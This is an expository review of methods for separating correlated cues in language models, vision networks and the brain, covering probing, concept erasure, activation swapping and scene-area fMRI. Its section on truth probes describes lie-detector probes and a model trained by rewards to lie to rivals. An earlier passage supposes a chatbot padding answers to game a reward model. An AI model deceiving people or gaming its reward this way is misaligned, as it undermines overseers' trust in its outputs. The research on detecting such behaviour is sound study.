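Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that correlation alone does not show that a cue is an artefact. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict favourable restaurant reviews. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers elsewhere might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Relying on "pizza" therefore threatens a model's reliability much more than relying on "amazing" does.

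Eisenstein also shows how unusual a language without predictive words would be. If reviews said only that food "is" or "isn't" "delicious" or "disappointing", and writers used "isn't" in 10% of both good and bad reviews, 90% of reviews containing "delicious" would be favourable. To make both the verb and the adjective uninformative, writers of good reviews would have to say "isn't disappointing" exactly as often as "is delicious", and writers of bad reviews would have to say "isn't delicious" exactly as often as "is disappointing". Real reviews can break this condition without anyone being biased.

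Two other replies reach similar conclusions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words that merely accompany a label from words the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

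The two positions suit different purposes. Gardner and colleagues are right that a test does not show whether a model understands negation if "amazing" alone is enough to solve it, though using "amazing" as evidence is not in itself a mistake, as Eisenstein argues. Neither approach settles every case, as Eisenstein acknowledges. Adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning, so the causal test cannot explain why a model should not treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Judging that requires knowing the task and how people wrote the examples.

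### Rewriting sentences

There are three main ways to separate cues in text. The most direct is to change one property of a sentence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two versions of this. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the word "pizza", and checks that the answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the answer, such as swapping the doctor and the actor. Linguists call two sentences that differ in only one property a minimal pair.

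Rewriting a sentence to change one cue can easily change others. Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" reverses the roles but also makes the sentence absurd, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. Replacing a common word with a rare one makes a sentence less probable, even if its grammar is equally good. HANS avoids the first problem through its choice of vocabulary, and some studies of grammar correct for the second by subtracting the effect of word frequency.

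A pair may leave another shortcut available. In *CxMP* (2026), a model reads "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and decides who provided the receipt. A model that always chose the first name would be right here, so the test also includes versions with the names swapped and the question changed. Mid-sized models' scores differed greatly between versions, which suggests that they relied partly on the names' position. Larger models were more consistent.

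Rewriting a whole dataset can preserve the artefacts it is meant to remove. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong simplifying assumptions, that edits to a biased dataset make single words uninformative only if about half of the edits change the label. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost all the predictive words disappeared from the edited questions. For a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many predictive words as the originals. This can happen because an editor who turns a positive review into a negative one by replacing "amazing" with "awful", for example, adds another negative review containing "awful".

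### Removing a construction from the training text

Researchers can change the training text instead of the test. They delete every example of a construction, train a new model, and see whether it still recognises the construction as good English. If it does, it must have learned from something other than direct examples.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" oddly precedes a plural. They found 2,448 in a training set of about 100 million words and removed them. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Training without the phrases lowered accuracy from about 70% to 47%. A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time. The paper gives chance as 6.25%,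 which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. The 47% accuracy is well above either figure.

The study's weak point is its filter, which found 17 of 18 examples in a check by hand, so a few dozen or more might have remained in the training text. To test whether leftover examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald put 300 of the phrases into an ungrammatical word order and removed the rest. Their conclusions did not change. They also removed related expressions such as "a few days is all we need", in which a plural also behaves like a singular. This lowered the probability the models gave to the unseen phrases more than removing an equal amount of other text did, so the models had apparently used the more common expressions to learn about the rare one.

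Later studies had less uniform results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered much larger training sets, of up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) returned to question formation, using amounts of text that a young child might hear.

| Study | Removed from the training text | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Chance |
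|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Mahowald | "a beautiful five days" | 70% | 47% | 6–20% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Words such as "anymore" with the negation they require | 86% | 54% | 50% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Questions that show where "which" and "who" may move | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, 50 million words | Questions that distinguish the two auxiliary rules | 54% | 54% | 50% |

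When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the direct examples from the larger of their training sets, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of four constructions. The exception was sentences such as "There are few cars", and they suspect their filter missed some of these examples. They also suggest that earlier successes may partly reflect leftover word combinations instead of generalisation. Their results come from one training run per condition. The constructions they tested differ from Misra and Mahowald's, so the studies do not directly contradict each other.

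The last row shows that an unchanged score can mean either that a model didn't need the removed examples or that it had learned little from them in the first place. Accuracy on questions did not fall when Yang and colleagues removed the decisive examples, but it had been barely above chance with them, so these small models had learned little that the filter could remove. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the same test, but it was trained on vastly more text, with no control over which examples it saw.

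Filtering also changes the proportions of what remains. English speakers can contract "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", and the training text contained no direct evidence of this restriction for the filter to remove. Accuracy on it still rose from 75% to 85% with the filtered version of the 50-million-word set. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting so many other questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common.

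Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, investigated what models learn from besides direct examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a trained model's preference. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 on other patterns.

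This is strong evidence that indirect examples matter, but the training text still contained direct examples, so the experiment does not show that indirect examples would be enough on their own. A model may also learn the form of an expression without its meaning. In *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), small models learned some of the grammar of sentences such as "I can't walk, let alone run", but scored 4.9% on a test of what such sentences imply, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1.

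### Crossing content with logical form

In everyday arguments, a believable conclusion is often a sign of good reasoning. To separate the two, researchers write arguments in all four combinations:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can fly. |
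| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All birds lay eggs. Snakes lay eggs. So snakes are birds. |

A model that calls an argument valid whenever its conclusion is plausible gives correct answers in the top left and bottom right cells and wrong answers in the other two. It would score 100% on a test that contained only arguments from the first two cells and 50% on a test balanced across all four. The influence of believability on judgements of validity is called the content effect, and psychologists studied it in people long before language models existed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used 1,280 such arguments to study the effect in language models, including how they represent validity and plausibility internally.

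*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared competition for language models that measures the content effect as the average of two accuracy gaps. One gap is between valid and invalid arguments and the other is between plausible and implausible ones, each balanced for the other property. The final score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a large effect greatly lowers the score. But the measure also captures biases unrelated to content. A model that calls every argument valid ignores content, yet its measured content effect is 50, because its accuracy gap is 100 points between valid and invalid arguments and zero between plausible and implausible ones.

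A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "All mammals can fly", so no set of valid arguments can fully isolate the effect of a false conclusion. If a model wrongly rejects the argument about whales, the cause may be the false premise instead of the conclusion. Invented words, as in "All wugs are daxes", remove beliefs about both, but they also make the text less familiar, so errors may again come from domain shift.

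### Length and style in judgements of quality

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. Suppose people always choose the better answer, and it is also the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 90% of the time. A chatbot trained to maximize its scores from this reward model could then raise them by padding its answers, and length would no longer be a reliable sign of quality.

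Comparing only answers of equal length would show whether a reward model relies on length, but editing answers to the same length may change their quality. Cutting a long answer can remove useful facts, and padding a short one makes it worse to read. Eisenstein's test helps separate length from quality. A good judge's rating should rise when someone adds a relevant fact, but not when they add empty sentences.

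Style raises the same difficulty when language models act as judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested how nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared summaries. The judges were biased towards machine-generated summaries, regardless of model size or whether a judge tended to favour the first or second position. They also had difficulty judging summaries that overlapped little. Some of the machine-generated summaries may have been better, so the preference alone does not prove that style decided the outcome. A more direct test would be to have a person rewrite a summary in a different style while keeping every fact, then check whether the judge's choice changes.

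## Reading and editing a network's internal representations

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, change it, and let the computation continue. A network that represents shape should differ internally from one that represents only texture, but correlated cues still make it hard to tell which one a researcher is looking at. The recorded activity is a list of numbers, and researchers have to relate it to labelled examples to learn what it represents. In natural data, those labels are confounded too.

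### What a probe's score means

Suppose a network represents only whether an animal has fur, and a researcher wants to know if it also represents whether the animal has a cat's outline. In 900 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, the animal has both features or neither. A probe trained to detect the outline from the network's activity uses the fur signal instead and scores 90%. On a balanced test set, where each of the four combinations of fur and outline makes up a quarter of the pictures, the same probe scores 50%.

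The network may still represent C despite the drop to 50%. It might represent both fur and outline, and the probe might have learned to read the fur because that signal was stronger. To check, the researcher can train a new probe on balanced pictures. If that probe also scores 50% despite plenty of training data, a simple classifier cannot read C from the network. Balanced pictures still carry the usual risk of domain shift.

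Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that an intermediate probe score is hard to interpret. They trained a language model to recognise contradictions between sentences while penalising it if a probe could detect negation words in its activity. The probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that depended on how often negation and contradiction occurred together in the data. A model that represented only contradiction would produce such a score, because contradiction predicts negation, but a model that still represented negation could produce it too.

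Control tasks address a different worry, that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They define *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

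A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but less selective, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

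A control task would not reveal the problem with the fur probe, because that probe does read something from the network's activity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also argues that control accuracy measures the probe's own capacity only if the network's representations do not help with the random task, and representations that identify each word clearly could help.

Researchers can also design a control for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher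 AUROC than their controls, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The average difference was 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so the probes used more than position.

### Shape inside a network that follows texture

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports synthetic tests in which probes read a property with high accuracy even though the network's task did not require it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's probes likewise found shape information in networks that usually classified images by texture.

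In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) asked how much of an object's outline a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet retains. They froze the network and trained a small read-out network on its last layer to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They then scored how well the marked area overlapped the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. The read-out scored 79.8, compared with 58.0 when the ResNet-50 had random connections and 82.2 when the researchers trained the whole system for the task. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which follows shape in conflict tests, scored slightly lower, at 76.4, so a stronger preference for shape did not make the outline easier to read.

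The read-out may have relied on texture, since a cat in an ordinary photograph has both an outline and a different texture from its background. When Islam and colleagues tested on photographs repainted with other textures, the standard network's score fell to 45.7, while the network trained on stylised images scored 60.3. Domain shift could explain part of the gap, because only the second network had trained on repainted pictures. The probes on conflict images are better evidence that texture-following networks represent shape, because the texture in those images gave no information about the shape label.

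Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of the last layer's 2,048 units encode each cue. A unit counts towards shape if it responds similarly to two copies of a photograph repainted with different textures, and towards texture if it responds similarly to different photographs repainted with the same texture. The standard network had an estimated 349 shape units and 692 texture units, compared with 536 and 477 after training on stylised images. But a BagNet that processes only 9 × 9 pixels at a time had an estimated 276 shape units, so the measure must include much besides an object's global shape.

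### Important features that take up little activity

Researchers often look for the directions in which a network's activity varies most, rather than training a probe for one property. They assume that these directions matter most to the network's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested that assumption by training small networks to output two unrelated properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones. Each property had its own output, so both were equally important to the task, and the networks got both right on every new string.

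*Representation biases* reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. A network can still report both properties perfectly despite this difference. In a simplified example, one unit signals the easy property as +3 or −3 and another signals the hard property as +1 or −1. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy property accounts for 90% of the total, but an output can read either property without error by checking only the sign of its unit.

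Analyses based on variance can therefore miss a feature that the network needs. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises activity by the few directions with the greatest variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy property but at chance for the hard one. Answers about the hard property stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions. Someone who saw only a plot of the first two would conclude that the network ignored the hard property.

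The order of learning and the frequency of a property both contribute to the imbalance. A property present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. There is no simple correction, because the ranking of properties also varies with the architecture and the images. In networks trained to report the colour, shape and texture of a single object, colour took up the most variance in plain CNNs, while shape did in ResNets, even though both kinds learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In pictures with three objects, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. So we can't conclude that a network's answers depend more on texture than on shape just because texture explains more of its activity.

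The imbalance can still affect which cue a later system uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' activity, using labels that both properties predicted equally well. The classifiers favoured the easy property more strongly as the two properties became more predictive.

To check that these representations affected the answers, the researchers averaged the activity for each value of a property, took the difference, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed every answer about that property, and only extremely large changes affected answers about the other. A smaller change was enough to reverse answers about the hard property, just as it takes a smaller change to turn +1 into −1 than +3 into −3. Each difference isolated one property because the researchers had made the two independent, whereas the same subtraction would mix correlated cues.

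### Erasing a concept

A common way to test whether a network uses a concept is to erase it and see whether performance falls:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Its weights define a direction *w* in the space of possible activity, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove the part of the activity *h* that lies along this direction: *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*.
3. Train another probe on what remains and repeat until no probe can read the concept.
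4. Measure how well the network now performs its original task.

In amnesic probing, researchers remove a concept from a network's representations and take a drop in performance as evidence that the network used the concept. Kumar and colleagues show that this inference fails when the concept and the task label are correlated, because the probe learns the wrong direction.

Consider a classifier that identifies professions from biographies. Its activity contains a profession signal *m* and a gender signal *p*, each +1 or −1, and its answer depends only on *m*. If most of the professors are men, a probe for gender may use both signals, for example with the direction 0.6*m* + 0.8*p*. Erasing that direction changes the profession signal to

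*m*′ = 0.64*m* − 0.48*p*

If professors and men are both coded as +1, the erasure lowers the signal for a male professor from 1 to 0.16 and raises it for a female professor from 1 to 1.12, so a classifier that previously ignored gender now depends on it. A second erasure in this two-signal example would remove everything left.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use profession even when the gender signal alone is perfectly accurate. Their proof applies to probes trained to maximise their margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If profession correctly separates those nearest examples, using it along with the gender signal moves them farther from the boundary, so the probe gives profession some weight even though its accuracy does not improve.

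They tested this on classifiers that they had kept from using a concept by training them only on examples where it had the same value. Erasing the concept should not have affected these classifiers, but repeatedly erasing negation reduced a contradiction classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. On artificial sentences where the concept and the label agreed 80% of the time, performance began to fall only after erasure had made the classifier more dependent on the concept. At that point, changing the concept in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

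Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the false conclusion that these classifiers used the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* similarly argues that if performance does not drop when a property is suppressed, the model does not need that property for the task, but that a drop does not show the property was important. Kumar and colleagues recommend first applying any removal method to a classifier known not to use the concept. If the method makes that classifier depend on the concept, its results on other classifiers are unreliable.

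### Swapping activity between inputs

Researchers can also replace part of a network's activity with activity from another input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain this with the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers". While the model processes the singular phrase, they replace the activity of one component with its value for the plural phrase, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes:

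effect = preference after the swap − original preference

A large effect shows that the component can influence the choice of verb. The two phrases differ almost only in number, so number is the likely cause. Swapping still requires inputs that separate the cues. With ordinary photographs of a cat and an elephant, the swap could transfer shape and texture together. To test shape alone, the researcher would need two pictures that differ in shape but share a texture.

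A feature may also be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search starts with a hypothesis about the computation, for example that the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb form. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the stored value with the one from another input should make the verb agree with that input's subject. An algorithm searches for directions in the activity along which such swaps produce the predicted answers. High accuracy on new pairs of inputs counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

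Because the algorithm looks for directions that change the answer, it can find some that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that *a* and *c* are both +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, while *b* is 0 for every ordinary sentence. The model's score for a singular verb is

score = *c* + 2*b*

The signal *a* has no effect on the answer. Suppose the search picks the direction halfway between *a* and *b*. Replacing a singular sentence's activity along that direction with a plural sentence's lowers both *a* and *b* by 1. The score changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, so the model chooses the plural verb, as predicted. The swap worked by activating *b*, which never varies in ordinary sentences, while *c*, the signal that normally decides the answer, stayed the same.

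Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of this illusion in 2023. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues raised a broader objection, proving under fairly general assumptions that a search with no limit on its complexity could match any network to any algorithm. A successful swap shows that an intervention can control the answer, but showing that the network ordinarily computes the answer that way also requires evidence that the chosen directions vary across ordinary inputs and affect the output on those inputs.

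### When the data never separate the cues

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labelled data could not separate gender from profession.

Their method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these directions, called sparse features, more easily than single units. The researchers estimated which features most affected the classifier's answers and found 67. For each one, they read the general text that most activated it and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's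 biographies, and set all 55 to zero.

The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
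| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the confounded biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features removed using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly followed gender. After SHIFT and retraining on data that still contained no male nurses or female professors, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced biographies. Choosing which features to remove by reading about them worked at least as well as removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set.

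People replaced the missing examples with their own judgement that a feature represents gender and that gender should not affect the answer. The first part is a factual claim that can be wrong, since a feature active on "she" in nurses' biographies might also carry information about nursing. General text helps test this claim because it shows the feature in contexts where gender and nursing do not always go together. The second part is a decision about the task, which more of the confounded biographies could not have settled.

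The experiment used a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, and a confound that people recognise easily. A person can remove only the features that the autoencoders have found, and these autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the model's activity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may overlook low-variance features that matter, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction.

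*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later applied SHIFT to a model with about 2 billion parameters and partly automated the judgement by asking a language model instead of a person to judge the features. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, but the procedure had already used information about the unwanted cue to select the candidate features, so it doesn't test whether the method can find an unknown confound. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same kind of biography test, with SHIFT as a baseline, so much of the evidence for these methods comes from one familiar example.

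Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea during training. Researchers first identify directions in the model's activity that represent an unwanted concept, then remove the activity along them throughout fine-tuning. The model must therefore learn the task without using those directions, whereas SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned to use the concept. This method also depends on people interpreting the directions correctly, and the model can still represent the concept in another way.

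### Probes for truth

A probe that could tell whether a language model represents its own statement as false might detect lies. But in ordinary text, truth is correlated with other properties. True statements are often more probable, more widely believed and closer to the answers the model's developers trained it to give. The labels used to train the probe also may not match what the model represents. We can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this doesn't tell us whether the model has that information. A probe with only two labels must call a statement true or false even when the model has no information about it.

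*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions, on statements by models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the character. A probe that follows the character's beliefs therefore fails the test, though a researcher interested in role-play might want such a probe.

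At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and another property:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more probable.
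- For a character's belief, the prompt said, for example, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
- For compliance, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROC for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means a probe consistently ranks false answers above true ones.

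| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
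| Facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the false answer was both compliant and more probable. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the characters were not in its training data. But other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three reversed tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

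A model can represent whether a claim is commonly believed separately from whether it is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that the direction separating falsehoods people believed in a particular era from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. The paper warns that its truth probes may be detecting coherence or likelihood rather than truth.

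A low score can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

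In a model trained by rewards to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for truth on rival trials, so the true bit was still decodable. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activity, but that low score did not mean the model had stopped representing the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples as well as truth labels for rival trials, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

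Retraining a probe for each condition created a similar false impression. In a Llama model with one prompt, a newly trained probe and one carried over from another prompt both read the bit perfectly on ally trials. On rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. A change in a probe's score from one prompt to another may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

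Jayabahu's experiment tests whether the truth can be decoded while the model lies, but not whether the model uses the truth to construct its lie. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit instead, none of them deceived reliably, so the experiment could not show whether a fact the model has inferred stays decodable while it lies about that fact.

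## Shape, texture and category in the visual cortex

Animals tend to have curved outlines and surfaces of fur, scales or feathers, while many tools are long, straight and smooth. A patch of cortex that responds more to pictures of animals than tools may therefore be responding to the outline, the surface or the category. Networks present the same problem, but neuroscientists cannot train a new brain on pictures in which they control how the cues are correlated, so they have to show pictures in which the cues vary independently.

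Most of the work concerns the ventral pathway, a chain of visual areas that supports recognition and runs from V1, at the back of the brain, to the temporal lobe. In monkeys, its later part is the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The corresponding human region, the occipitotemporal cortex, contains areas that neuroscientists name after the pictures that activate them most, such as faces, bodies, scenes or objects. These names can be misleading. In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016) found that the lateral occipital cortex, usually described as selective for objects, responded more to smooth surfaces than to textured ones, whether or not the picture showed an object. The face area also responded more to smooth faces than to the same faces with freckles.

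### Three explanations of the scene areas

Three areas of the human brain respond more to places than to objects. Some researchers thought these areas represent simple image properties, such as the amount of fine detail at each orientation, while others proposed spatial properties, such as distance, and still others the categories of things in the scene. Most earlier experiments used pictures chosen to vary the property of interest. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant, 2015) instead compared the three proposals on the fMRI responses of four people to 1,386 varied photographs.

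They described every photograph in three ways:

- nine numbers for its Fourier power, which is the amount of coarse and fine detail at each of four orientations, plus the total
- one of five distances to its main content, as judged by human raters
- 19 labels for what it contained, such as land mammal, furniture, sky or building.

For each description, they fitted an encoding model to the responses to 1,260 photographs and used it to predict the responses to the other 126.

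All three models predicted responses in the scene areas well, and each seemed to confirm the proposal behind it. The areas responded more to distant scenes than to near ones, more to buildings and landscapes than to animals, and, less consistently, more to horizontal and vertical detail than to diagonal detail. The category model predicted best in two areas and did about as well as the distance model in the third. But when the researchers partitioned the variance, they found that all three models shared most of the variance that any of them explained, and that only the category model explained variance the other two did not.

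The photographs account for much of this overlap. A distant scene often has a thin horizon, which adds fine horizontal detail, and it usually contains sky or buildings. Features from different descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.11, but the correlations tended to be high among the features that drive activity in the scene areas. The pictures from two earlier studies of distance showed the same link between distance and detail.

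The fitted weights were misleading even in areas whose function is better understood. They suggested that V1 responds to fruit and vegetables, and the face area to fine diagonal detail. Prediction accuracy was a better guide in these areas, where the Fourier model was clearly the most accurate in V1 and the category model in the face area. No model was clearly the most accurate in the scene areas.

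The unique share for category is weak evidence that the scene areas represent categories. Nineteen labels describe a photograph more fully than five distances, so they may capture spatial layout that the distance ratings missed. In the same way, measuring shape poorly gives texture a unique share. Lescroart and colleagues found no good basis for preferring any of the three proposals.

### Crossing shape with category

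Researchers can separate the effects of shape and category by choosing pictures in which the two are independent. *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations* (Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) uses 54 greyscale pictures on a white background, one for each combination of six categories and nine types of shape. The categories are minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools. An owl and a bunch of grapes, for example, have the same type of shape. Sixteen people arranged the pictures by shape similarity and by category similarity, and the two sets of judgements had a correlation of −0.01.

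A separate group, 14 of whom were included in the analysis, viewed the pictures in a scanner and judged whether each object was larger or smaller in real life than the one before. For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how much the patterns of activity in a brain area differed, then compared these differences with the judged differences in shape and category. The owl and the grapes should produce similar patterns in an area that represents shape, while the owl's pattern should be closer to another animal's in an area that represents category.

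| Areas | Shape information | Category information |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | yes | no |
| Scene areas | yes | no |
| Occipitotemporal areas for objects, faces, bodies and hands | yes | yes |
| Superior parietal lobe | yes | yes |
| Other parietal areas tested, and prefrontal cortex | no | yes |

Shape information declined and category information increased from the back of the brain to the front. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same trend within the ventral pathway. Its measure of shape information fell from 18% in V1 to 10% at the front of the ventral temporal cortex, while its measure of category information rose from −6% to 40%.

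The scene areas showed no category information in this experiment, although the category model had predicted their responses to photographs well. The two results are compatible, since an isolated object on a white background has no sky, land or buildings around it. Conclusions about what an area represents can therefore depend heavily on the pictures used.

Bracci and Op de Beeck did not vary texture independently of category. They removed colour from the images, but an owl's feathers were still visible, so some of the category information could be information about surface texture. They argue that such large variations in shape also vary other visual properties, which makes it unlikely that any one of them explains the result. This argument is reasonable for a varied category such as fruit and vegetables. It is less convincing for animals, which matters because the category information in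 the ventral areas was mainly about the difference between animals and everything else.

Bracci and colleagues (2019) later separated what an object looks like from what it is, using objects such as a mug shaped like a cow. They found that the ventral temporal cortex did not represent such objects by whether they were really animals, probably because it preferentially processes visual features typical of animals. Hu, Chun and Xu (2026), in *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, report some regions that respond more strongly to spiky objects than to stubby ones, whether or not they are animate, and others that respond more strongly to animate objects or to inanimate ones, whatever their spikiness. But spikiness is only one dimension of shape, so a region whose response doesn't depend on it could still be responding to curvature, a face or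 fur.

### Texforms and texture statistics

Another approach is to make the object unrecognisable and see which responses remain. A *texform* is a synthesised image that keeps the local texture and coarse form of a photograph but has no clear contours, so people cannot tell what it shows. *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours* (Long and Konkle, 2018) describes a set of texforms made from 120 pictures, with 30 each of big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects.

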